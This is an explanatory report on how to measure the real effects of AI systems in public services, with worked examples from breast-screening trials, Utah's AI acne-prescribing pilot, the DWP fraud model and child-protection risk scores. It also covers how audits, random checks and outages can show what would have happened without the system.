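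The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study directly tested replacing one of two radiologists with AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results, and the AI served as a third reader. Examinations above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them, so the trial was not fully silent. Because each examination had three separate readings, the researchers could compare combinations of readers. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

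MASAI, a larger Swedish trial, changed the workflow more. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Reading work fell by 44.2%, which implies that nearly nine in ten examinations in the AI group had only one reader.

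The main question was whether this led to more interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
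| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI workflow if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 met that standard. The result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

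Sensitivity is the number of screen-detected cancers divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. It rose here mostly because radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced only after two years, and some might never have caused trouble. Sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, so harmless early growths probably don't explain the whole increase.

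MASAI's control group worked by the existing method, so the trial came close to a comparison with a service that had never adopted AI. Such comparisons need very many women. Sánchez notes that an interim analysis of 80,033 participants found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

Britain is preparing a larger trial. The University of Warwick's *EDITH* describes a plan to include 660,000 women at 30 screening centres, unless they opt out. One group will have the usual two human readers. In a second group, AI will look for cancers after a human reader, and in a third it will first sort the images into high and low risk. A human will read every image, and humans will settle disagreements. If the groups are equal in size, each will be about four times as large as MASAI's, which would roughly halve the uncertainty due to chance.

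The ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), listed the EDITH trial as not yet recruiting in November 2025, and the trial team's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) is dated 19 May 2026. The trial should take four years. Its main outcomes are the rates at which readers detect cancer and recall women for further tests. The researchers will then follow the women for another four years to see who develops cancer later, so screening programmes will not have the full results until the 2030s.

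#### What is lost with the second reader

Two independent readers make it possible to estimate how many cancers both of them miss. Suppose each finds 400 cancers in a year, and 320 of these are the same. Each reader has found 80% of the other's cancers. If that is also the share each finds of all the cancers, the total is

400 × 400 ÷ 320 = 500.

Together the two radiologists found 480 cancers, so about 20 went undetected. The true number is probably higher, because if a cancer is faint enough for one radiologist to miss, the other is likely to miss it too. But a programme can make this estimate every year without waiting for interval cancers.

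A human and an AI system can also serve as the two readers if the human decides before seeing the AI's marks. In a workflow like MASAI's, most women have one human reader, who sees the marks before deciding, so the two readings can no longer be used to estimate missed cancers. A cancer that both miss appears in the records only when the woman falls ill or returns for her next screening.

The loss also affects tests of later versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions of a mammography AI on past examinations from Norway, where two radiologists read each mammogram. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, which MASAI used. There was no real difference for interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). Such tests need past cases in which people found cancers without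 the AI's help. If one reader works with the AI on most images, new records will contain fewer cancers that the AI overlooked, and the next version will look better than it is.

A screening programme could keep a second human reader for a random sample of examinations, but cancer is so rare that a small sample would contain too few cases to show much. If the programme screens 50,000 women a year and a second person reads 2% of the examinations, those 1,000 women will include about six with cancers that screening can find. Reading 20% would include about 60, but would cost ten times as much. The programme would also need to keep enough trained radiologists, and it may have adopted AI because it could not recruit them.

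### Recording the same cases in two ways

A shadow process can also deal with changes in how an organisation keeps its records. **Dual coding** means classifying the same cases by both the old and the new method for a period. The analyst then calculates

conversion ratio = number counted by the new method ÷ number counted by the old method.

Suppose the benefits office introduces new forms along with its AI system, and the forms change what counts as an error. Staff check 2,000 finished claims by both definitions and count 160 errors by the old one and 120 by the new one. The ratio is 0.75, so last year's error rate of 8% corresponds to 6% under the new definition. If the office now records 6%, its accuracy has not improved, even though the published error rate has fallen by two points.

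The ratio has its own margin of error. If all 120 errors also counted under the old definition, the ratio is probably between about 0.68 and 0.82, which puts last year's converted rate between 5.5% and 6.5%.

National statistics offices have for decades compared old and new methods by applying both to the same records. The United States began classifying deaths by the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999. To measure the effect of the change, its National Center for Health Statistics coded a large set of deaths from 1996 under both the ninth and tenth revisions. The tenth revision attributed about 70% as many deaths to influenza and pneumonia as the ninth, partly because under the new rules pneumonia was more often classified as a consequence of another illness. Recorded deaths from the two diseases fell from about 92,000 in 1998 to about 64,000 in 1999. Since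 70% of the 1998 figure is also about 64,000, the change in classification explains nearly the whole fall.

For Alzheimer's disease the ratio was about 1.55, and for all cancers together it was close to 1. An office should likewise calculate a separate ratio for each kind of error, because a single average would be wrong for most of them and would shift whenever the mix of cases changed. The office also has to do the dual coding while someone still knows the old method. Dual coding makes the two sets of figures comparable but doesn't show which method is more accurate.

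The American coders could start from the same death certificates under both systems. With AI scribes, the software writes the medical note, so coding that note twice would not show whether the scribe had changed what the note contains. A hospital would need to have some consultations written up twice, once by the scribe and once by a doctor who has not seen the scribe's draft, and then compare the diagnosis codes from each version.

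### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from a set of approved skin treatments. The state's 12-month contract with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), specifies that the state is not endorsing the product.

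Doctors' involvement shrinks in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out from the company's own description:

1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
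3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, together with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a clinician.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different timetable, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

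The first stage can reveal frequent mistakes, and doctors can stop them before they do harm. But 100 cases are too few for a precise test of the 95% standard. If the doctors' true rate of disagreement were 7%, the system would still have about a 29% chance of passing. The doctors are also judging a prescription the AI has already written. In a true shadow process, they would first choose a treatment from the photographs and questionnaire, then compare it with the AI's. Agreement in the pilot means that they find the AI's choice acceptable, which is an easier standard than choosing the same treatment.

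The absence of serious harm in this stage is evidence about the AI and two doctors working together. Patients don't receive the AI's unaided decisions until the second stage. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate is probably below 0.6%, or one in 167. A rate just under that would still be fairly high for a mild condition treated with creams. The second stage also has one reviewer per case instead of two, so it no longer measures how often doctors disagree with each other.

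By the third stage, gradual changes are hard to see. Suppose the system issues 500 prescriptions a month and doctors review 50 of them. If an update raised the disagreement rate from 5% to 10%, the expected disagreements in the monthly sample would rise from two or three to five, a difference that could easily be chance. A serious mistake that occurred once in 1,000 prescriptions would have only a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. The extra reviews would catch it if the patient reported a side effect. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients also have weekly check-ins, and those who are not improving go to a clinician. A patient who stopped using the app would be harder to trace.

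None of the three stages, as Nolla Health describes them, includes patients treated without the AI. The company sends the state monthly reports on how many people it has served and any outcomes it has seen, but these cannot show whether patients do better with the AI than they would have without it. Doctronic's pilot has a similar gap. About three months after its launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the state had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most outcome measures to later phases.

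The company argues that the acne app treats people who would otherwise wait a long time or get no care. This claim can still be tested because dermatologists in Utah continue to treat acne in the ordinary way. The company could offer the app to applicants in random order and compare the skin of those who have it with the skin of those still waiting for it.

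## What have public-sector audits found?

Public auditors usually examine an AI system after an agency has bought it. By then, someone has already decided whether to keep a comparison with work done without the system. An **audit of compliance** checks whether the agency followed the rules, for example by testing the system for bias, publishing a description of it and having staff review its decisions. An **audit of effect** compares outcomes with what they would have been without the system. An agency can pass an audit of compliance without having the evidence needed for an audit of effect. The UK government acknowledged in its guidance on evaluating AI, updated in July 2025, that few studies of effect existed so far.

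### What official rules require

The guidance asks departments to document "business as usual" before launch, but this can be difficult. The system may take over work that depended on judgement and that nobody measured, or do something staff never did. Departments can also install software quickly, leaving little time to collect a baseline. The government advises them to adjust their existing monitoring early enough to capture the old process, and to work out which missing figures they can still collect afterwards.

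If everyone must have access to the system, the guidance suggests randomising encouragement instead. Evaluators give a randomly chosen group extra training or reminders and leave the others to decide for themselves. Suppose 70% of the encouraged caseworkers in the benefits office use the system and 40% of the others do, and their error rates are 6.6% and 7.2%. Encouragement raised use by 30 percentage points and lowered errors by 0.6 points, so the estimated effect of using the system is

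0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 percentage points.

The estimate assumes that the training reduces errors only by getting people to use the system. It applies only to caseworkers who would use the system if encouraged but not otherwise. In an office that has already reorganised around the system, it compares work done with the system to work done with it switched off.

American and European rules focus on safety and performance. The US Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on federal use of AI requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them, write an impact assessment and keep monitoring them, but it does not require a control group. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their performance in use, and the organisations that use them to monitor how they operate. A supplier could meet these duties without knowing whether its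 system improves on the process it replaced. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### What auditors could establish

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch government organisations about their AI. The organisations reported 433 systems, of which 167 were experiments and 141 were no longer in use. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, sometimes because they had never set goals for it.

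Even when an organisation knows that a system met expectations, the old process might have met them too. The Dutch figures are also self-reported. Organisations said that 82 of the 141 discontinued systems had performed as expected or better, and that some ended only because nobody had the capacity to develop them further. An agency's decision to keep or drop a system is therefore weak evidence of whether it worked.

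The Court's other findings are about compliance. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the national Algorithm Register. Britain's records are also incomplete. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026), departments had published only 125 records of their algorithms by March 2026, and officials knew that some were missing. Eleven of the records mentioned fraud. A complete register would help auditors find the systems, but an entry does not show what a system has changed.

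The Australian National Audit Office reached a similar result in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), judging the tax office's arrangements for governing AI only partly effective. That finding concerns policies, responsibilities and monitoring. It does not show whether the tax office's models collect more tax than its earlier methods would have.

City inspectors in the United States have examined the effects of predictive policing, in which software estimates where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. In 2019 the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission reviewed the police department's use of PredPol, which marks small areas for extra patrols. Problems with the department's data made it hard to determine whether the system had reduced crime. If officers do not reliably record where they patrolled and for how long, an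 analyst cannot tell whether they acted on the predictions.

Chicago's police used a model that scored people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. They had stopped using it by the time the city's inspector general published an advisory on it in January 2020. The advisory listed unreliable scores, poor training and weak control over who could see the scores. These faults gave good reason to distrust the model, but they do not show how it affected shootings. Researchers at RAND had tried to measure that effect for an early version by comparing people on the police's 2013 list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. Because nobody had assigned people to the list at random, the result depends on how well the researchers matched the two groups.

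### How do agencies count fraud that never happened?

Agencies often justify AI by the money it saves, but every estimate of savings relies on an assumption about what would have happened without the AI, even if nobody states it. When an office discovers a false claim after paying it, the loss appears in its accounts, but if a check stops the claim before payment or deters someone from making it, there may be nothing to investigate.

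The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, spoke to 24 government counter-fraud teams for *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025). Most of its case studies had positive results, but public bodies could not always say how much they had saved. Of the 14 public-sector uses of data analytics it described, 11 looked for wrong payments already made, two aimed to stop them beforehand and one did both. Prevention can be the better use of money, because the agency does not have to recover what it has paid, but officials found prevented fraud especially hard to quantify.

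The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, uses assumptions to estimate what it cannot measure. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the department adds the past overpayment it has found, reduced to allow for debts it will never recover, to the overpayment it has prevented. The prevented amount depends on how long the mistake would otherwise have lasted.

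Suppose the department finds that it has overpaid someone by £100 a month for six months and expects to recover half. If it assumes that the mistake would have lasted another year, the saving is £300 + £1,200 = £1,500. If it assumes two more years, the saving from the same case and the same work is £2,700.

The department revised such assumptions in 2023–24, so each overpayment it detected from 2024–25 onwards added more to its reported savings. Those savings rose from £1.35 billion in 2023–24 to £2.0 billion in 2024–25, and the auditors' explanation implies that some of this increase came from the revision.

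Larger estimates can rest on very little evidence. Britain's Government Digital Service has suggested that data analytics could save the government up to £6 billion a year by reducing fraud and waste. It took the savings from one example at the Department for Work and Pensions and applied them to the estimated level of fraud and error across government, without counting the cost of achieving them. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government use of data analytics* (2026) records that, when MPs asked about the figure, the senior official responsible said it illustrated possible benefits and was not a target.

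### The Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. According to the National Audit Office, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began using a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud risk in May 2022. Requests above a certain score go to a caseworker, who decides whether to pay.

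The model is useful to study because the department has published three kinds of evidence about it: estimates of total fraud, a count of what the model stopped, and a comparison with randomly chosen requests. They give very different impressions of its value. The estimates of total fraud appear in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official.

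| Period | Estimated fraud in advances | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months covered by a 2020 audit | £100m–£150m | £67m–£100m |
| 2021–22 | £20m–£85m | £20m–£85m |
| 2024–25 | £0m–£60m | £0m–£60m |

A before-and-after comparison of the first and last rows would put the benefit at between £7 million and £100 million a year. But Schofield credits the model with directly saving less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that caseworkers then rejected. The National Audit Office reports the department's estimate as £4.4 million, or about £1.5 million a year. On these figures, the model directly accounts for between 1.5% and 21% of the fall in fraud.

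#### Why did fraud fall?

Much of the fall may have come before the model was in use. The 2021–22 estimate covers the year to March 2022, which ended two months before the start date the auditors give. But *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) dates the tool to 2021, so an early version may have been running for part of 2021–22.

The department also introduced other controls. At a House of Commons hearing in December 2025, Schofield told MPs that it had been "clamping right down" on identity checks and other verification, with limited use of machine learning. In his letter, he credits the controls as a whole with preventing far more fraud than the model stopped directly. Because the controls applied to the same requests over the same years, the totals don't show how much fraud each one prevented.

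The size of the fall is uncertain too. The ranges for 2021–22 and 2024–25 overlap, so fraud could have been £50 million in both years. The 2021–22 estimate also used a wider definition of fraud than the 2020 audit, so the early fall would look larger on a constant definition. Schofield explains that the department has no formal programme of random checks on advances, so it infers the amount from its wider fraud statistics. One MP objected to the 2024–25 range, saying the true figure could not be zero, and an official replied that it might be as low as £5 million.

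A small random check would give a much better estimate. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Suppose investigators checked 1,000 of them and found fraud in 30. If fraudulent advances are about as large as the rest and the investigators catch every fraud in the sample, the estimate would be 3% of spending, or £24 million. Allowing for sampling error, the range would be about £16–£33 million, instead of £0–£60 million.

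#### The count of rejected requests is not an effect

The £4.4 million is a much closer measure of the model's effect than the fall in total fraud, but it still counts actions instead of comparing results with and without the model. Another check might have stopped some of the 7,000 requests anyway. Caseworkers may have rejected some honest requests, and some people who were refused might have succeeded on a second try. Each of these would make the true saving smaller. Deterrence would make it larger, because people who expect a check may never send a false request.

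Measuring the model's effect also requires choosing what to compare it with. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record published in December 2025, the department previously required all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. The record credits the model and other automated controls with allowing a more targeted approach. A comparison with never having adopted the model would therefore set today's arrangements against appointments for everyone, and count staff time and claimants' journeys as well as fraud.

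As Trendall recounts, the high estimate from the 2020 audit describes fraud after the department had opened online applications for advances, so it can't serve as a baseline for how much fraud got past face-to-face checks. The face-to-face appointments may have stopped more fraud than the current controls do, but at a much higher cost.

The cost of the model is also unknown. The department told the National Audit Office that it could not separate spending on the model from the rest of its data analytics spending, so nobody can say whether £4.4 million covered the cost of building and running it.

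#### What "three times more effective" means

The department did keep one real comparison, because it sends caseworkers a mix of requests flagged by the model and requests from a control group. The transparency record describes the control group as a stratified random sample, which means an analyst divides the requests into groups and draws some from each at random. Caseworkers see no risk score and do not know which referrals came from the model. If they knew, they might search the flagged requests harder and find more wrong with them.

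The National Audit Office confirms, in its account of the department's assessment, that in 2024–25 caseworkers found about three times as much fraud per request among those the model had flagged as in the control group.

That result is compatible with small savings, because it describes the quality of each referral and not the total amount of fraud stopped:

savings = requests flagged × share rejected × average value.

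The department has not published the share rejected in either group. The table shows what the public figures would imply under three possible values, assuming there were 1.4 million requests a year and caseworkers recognised every fraud.

| Fraud among random requests | Fraud among flagged requests | Flagged over three years | Honest people flagged | Share of all fraud stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
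| 1% | 3% | 233,000 | 226,000 | 17% |
| 3% | 9% | 78,000 | 71,000 | 6% |
| 5% | 15% | 47,000 | 40,000 | 3% |

In every row the model is three times as good as chance but misses more than four-fifths of the fraud. Most of the people it flags are honest. Flagged requests that caseworkers later approved were delayed by a median of one day compared with automatic approval, and claimants may also have had to find extra evidence.

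The random comparison also gives a better estimate of the model's own contribution. If caseworkers had reviewed the same number of requests at random, they would have found about a third as much fraud. Using the model to choose requests would then account for the other two-thirds of the £4.4 million, or roughly £2.9 million over three years, assuming the 2024–25 ratio held throughout.

However, random choice is a low standard, and the department would be unlikely to use it in place of the model. Experienced caseworkers or a few simple rules might also do better than chance, but the published comparison does not test the model against either.

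The threefold figure also describes a version of the model that the department planned to retrain. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to MPs in July 2026 about a further assessment of the model's effectiveness, so the 2025 figures should not be treated as a measure of its current performance.

#### Which groups could the department check for bias?

British equality law protects nine characteristics, and the department could check the model's treatment of only one of them, age. Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer questions about characteristics such as ethnicity. The department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the people concerned have answered, and too few of those flagged by the model had. It knows everyone's age because claimants give their date of birth. It also looked at nationality, reported illness and whether the claim came from a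 couple, none of which the law protects in that form.

*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published by the Department for Work and Pensions, compares groups by the share of their requests that the model flags and the share of those flagged requests that caseworkers reject. The department divides each group's rate by the rate for the largest group and treats a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable. If the model flags a group more often and caseworkers also reject a larger share of its flagged requests, the department takes this as a sign that the model flags the group more because fraud is more common in it.

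The model flagged people aged 45 and over more often than people aged 35 to 44, but its flags for the older group were less often correct. This is fairly good evidence that it was sending too many older people for review.

The result for foreign nationals is less clear. The model flagged their requests more often than those of British nationals, and caseworkers rejected the same share of flagged requests from both groups. The department considered this inconsistent and decided to retrain the model. But these two rates alone are not enough to tell whether the extra scrutiny was justified.

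Suppose British and foreign nationals each make 1,000 requests. The model flags 20 requests from British nationals and 40 from foreign nationals. In each group, 15% of the flagged requests are fraudulent, which is three from British nationals and six from foreign nationals.

| True fraud rate, British | True fraud rate, foreign | Share of British fraud caught | Share of foreign fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
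| 5% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| 5% | 5% | 6% | 12% |

In the first row, the model flags foreign nationals twice as often because fraud is twice as common among their requests. In the second, fraud is equally common among foreign nationals and everyone else, but honest foreign nationals are twice as likely to face a review. The flagged requests look identical in the two cases. The random control group, if it were large enough, could reveal the difference by showing how common fraud is among all requests from foreign nationals and from everyone else.

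The IMA, the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, later visited the department and was assured that the model does not use nationality, or anything similar, as a risk factor (IMA, 2026). That assurance covers the model's inputs, but a model with compliant inputs can still flag one nationality more often if it uses other information that differs between nationalities, such as length of employment history. The department's own figures had already shown a difference in outcomes.

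### What random checks make possible

When an algorithm selects which cases an agency investigates, the agency learns the outcomes of only those cases, a problem known as selective labels. The Dutch data protection authority has therefore argued that agencies should combine selection by algorithm with random samples, which also give a representative picture of each group.

Random checks burden honest people who have given no cause for suspicion. An algorithm does the same to many of the honest people it flags, as the advances model shows. A random sample spreads this burden evenly, and an agency can keep it small, but the agency still needs to explain why it checks people it has no reason to suspect.

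The DWP already does this for its main benefits. Each year it checks random samples of claims for five or six benefits to estimate how much it has paid in error. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) records that the benefits sampled for the 2025–26 estimates made up 91% of spending. Overpayments of Universal Credit fell from 9.7% to 8.5% of spending in a year, the lowest rate since the benefit's full introduction.

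These samples measure the level of fraud and error well, but do not show why it changes. In 2025 the department was testing three further models, aimed at people who under-report earnings from self-employment, hide savings or fail to declare a partner. It already had a baseline for each from its samples, which put overpayments from these causes in 2024–25 at about £1.6 billion, £0.9 billion and £1.2 billion respectively. But most of the fall in Universal Credit overpayments the following year was in fraud involving earnings. An evaluator of the self-employment model would have to separate its effect from whatever else was driving that decline, which would be possible if a random group of claims were left unscored by the model.

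The same figures contain a large change in case mix. The overpayment rate across all benefits fell by only 0.1 percentage points, although the rate for Universal Credit fell by 1.2. Universal Credit had grown from 22.3% to 25.7% of all benefit spending, partly because the department was moving people onto it from older benefits. Its contribution to the overall rate was therefore

9.7% × 22.3% ≈ 2.2 percentage points in 2024–25

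8.5% × 25.7% ≈ 2.2 percentage points in 2025–26.

A large improvement in one benefit barely changed the overall rate, so an auditor who judged a Universal Credit model by that rate would have missed the improvement. MPs use the overall rate to hold the department to account. According to Beyond the Vote's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2026), a summary of a Public Accounts Committee report, the committee found the previous year's fall from 3.6% to 3.3% insufficient and the department's target of 2.8% unambitious.

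#### A random sample needs the same definition of error

A random sample is useful as a control group only if reviewers judge it the same way as the targeted cases. The department also runs Targeted Case Review, in which staff re-examine existing Universal Credit claims. Rules based on data analysis select most of the claims, and some are chosen at random. In 2024–25 reviewers found something wrong in 20% of them. The figure was 24% in the random sample for the annual fraud statistics.

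The annual statistics count any mistake of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones, so this comparison does not show that the department would have done better to choose claims at random. The department's own analysis found that targeting raises the share of claims with errors by around 12 percentage points. The two results are compatible if the department calculated the 12-point figure from claims reviewed to the same standard, but the National Audit Office does not describe the calculation. The safest comparison would use the random claims within the review programme, checked by the same staff using the same definition of error.

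#### Random tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service has long audited a random sample of tax returns through its National Research Program, alongside its audits of suspicious returns. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used these data to study how the agency chooses whom to audit. Tax returns do not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They found the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

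Differences in under-reporting did not explain this gap. The evidence comes from the random audits, which measure how much tax people in each group fail to report, whether or not the agency would have selected them. Ordinary audits could not have provided this evidence because they cover only people the agency already suspected.

The researchers could also simulate other ways of choosing returns, because the random audits had shown how much tax each return left unreported. Choosing the returns with the most unreported tax would not have led to more audits of Black taxpayers. Concentrating on wrongly claimed tax credits, or trying to minimise the number of audits that find nothing, did tend to raise their audit rate. The disparity therefore depended on what the agency designed its selection method to find. The method did not use race, so an audit of the method that checked only for that would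 have found nothing wrong.

Researchers can also use a sample like this to answer questions that nobody had in mind when it began. The agency created the programme to estimate unpaid tax and improve its selection of returns, and researchers later used the same records to study racial disparity. An agency that ends its random checks to save money also loses the data it would need to answer such later questions.

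### A randomised trial in child protection

Random checks show how well an algorithm selects cases, but an agency has to compare outcomes with and without the algorithm to learn whether it improves people's lives. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) made this comparison in an American child-protection service, where staff discuss whether to investigate reports that a child may be at risk. The researchers randomly varied whether staff could see an algorithm's risk score during that discussion. Access to the algorithm reduced injuries to children by 29%.

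If the researchers had counted confirmed cases of abuse, they would have faced selective labels, because the service confirms abuse only where it investigates. A score that led to more investigations could then have appeared to increase abuse. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so the researchers could follow the children in both groups the same way.

The trial also shows why an audit of the model's predictions would not have been enough. Grimon and Mills suggest that having the score changed what staff discussed and let them concentrate more on details of the report that the algorithm did not take into account. The benefit did not come from staff simply investigating the children with the highest scores, so an auditor who measured how often staff agreed with the algorithm might have concluded that they were ignoring it and that it had little effect.

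The 29% is the effect of giving these staff a score without otherwise changing how they worked. If the service later ended its discussions and let the algorithm decide, it would remove what seems to have produced the gain, and the trial's result would no longer apply. Even without such a decision, contamination or deskilling could change the result.

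## What can be learned once the comparison is gone?

Most offices have no past trial like the one in child protection. Suppose the benefits office began putting every claim through its AI system two years ago, kept only patchy records of the old process and has no holdout group. It can still learn something about the system's effect, but each method needs assumptions that a randomised trial would have made unnecessary. The methods also make different comparisons.

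| Method | What stands in for the missing evidence | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outages and faults | The same staff while the system is down or wrong | Switch-off |
| Re-deciding old cases | People who decide past cases by hand today | Rebuilt-alternative |
| Non-users and late adopters | People or sites without the system | Never-adopted |
| Synthetic control | A weighted mixture of other sites | Never-adopted |
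| Judged estimates | An opinion of how the work would have gone | Switch-off or never-adopted, depending on the question |
| Bounds | The best and worst that the missing outcomes could be | Never-adopted or previous-version |

### Outages, bans and faults

An outage works like an unplanned withdrawal test. The analyst compares work done during the outage with work done at similar times when the system was running. This comparison is fair only if the outage had nothing to do with the work. If the system crashed under heavy demand, the results would also reflect differences between busy and quiet days that exist even without an outage.

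Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of 5,868 disruptions at 30 providers of AI and related computing services. Providers gave no cause in 95% of their reports. Among disruptions to AI models with a stated cause, 19% came from overload. Wu then matched the registry with public records of Ethereum, a shared digital ledger on which automated programs trade. The ledger shows when someone releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade. After an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing new programs changed as follows.

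| | Accounts releasing programs (normal = 1) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

The first-day fall in releases could be a delay or a loss. If programmers had only postponed their releases, they would have made up the shortfall later. Total releases over the four days were still 15% below normal, but the confidence interval ran from a 31% loss to almost no loss, and some programmers may have caught up after the fourth day. Existing programs, which trade without consulting an AI model, kept working at 99% of their usual rate.

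The ledger does not show which provider each person used, or who switched during a disruption. If many people switched, the result understates what they would lose without any AI. The result is more useful to an office that wants to know what happens when one supplier fails.

A ban can remove a tool for longer. On 31 March 2023 the Italian government banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers in Italy with similar ones in France and Portugal, using data on 88,022 users of GitHub, a website for sharing code. During the ban, Italian output, counted as new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4%. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter who had joined GitHub most recently, and did not change significantly among the rest.

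The result depends on the length of the study. Kreitmeir and Raschky, whose earlier work Bonabi and colleagues describe, compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it. They found no significant overall change, and less experienced programmers seemed to do more and better work without ChatGPT. In the four-week study, output was down by 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4% in successive weeks, and only the first fall was statistically significant at the 5% level. Some Italians may also have got round the ban with software that hid their location, which would make the measured effect too small.

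Outages and bans estimate the switch-off comparison, so the results also reflect any skills people have lost and what they have learned from the tool, as in the customer support outages. The Italian ban in April 2023 probably came close to the never-adopted comparison, because ChatGPT was only about four months old and few programmers could have reorganised their work around it, but the same ban in 2026 would not come close.

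#### A faulty risk score in Allegheny County

When a system temporarily gives wrong answers, the errors can show how much people depend on it. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for its child-protection hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The score, from 1 to 20, reflects the chance that a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. Staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk cases.

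A fault in the software gave the model wrong inputs, mostly by replacing real entries in a family's record with zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Staff could still read the county's records and had heard the call, so they often recognised a serious case even when its score was too low.

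The fault also lets us estimate the score's effect. In cases that should have required a supervisor's approval, staff investigated at about the same rate whether the displayed score was high or far too low, so a correct score seems to have made little difference to these cases. But the investigation rate for the same kind of case rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards, so a before-and-after comparison gives a different answer.

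Staff may have learned from the tool which family histories to take seriously, and applied that knowledge even when the score was wrong. In that case both results could be right, because adopting the tool could have a large effect even if switching it off had a small one. Something else may also have changed in August 2016, although De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in policy or in the types of calls.

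Using a fault this way requires the errors to be unrelated to anything else that affects the decision. That is doubtful here, because a false zero can affect only a family with something on record, and staff could see that record. The staff had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would catch as many mistakes. If they would not, a similar fault today could have a much larger effect.

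### Re-deciding old cases by hand

An office can take a random sample of past cases and have people decide them again without seeing the system's decisions. To estimate what the old process would have done, these reviewers need the file as it stood at the time, the rules then in force and the habits of the staff who used to do the work. But reviewers usually apply today's rules to everything now known about the case.

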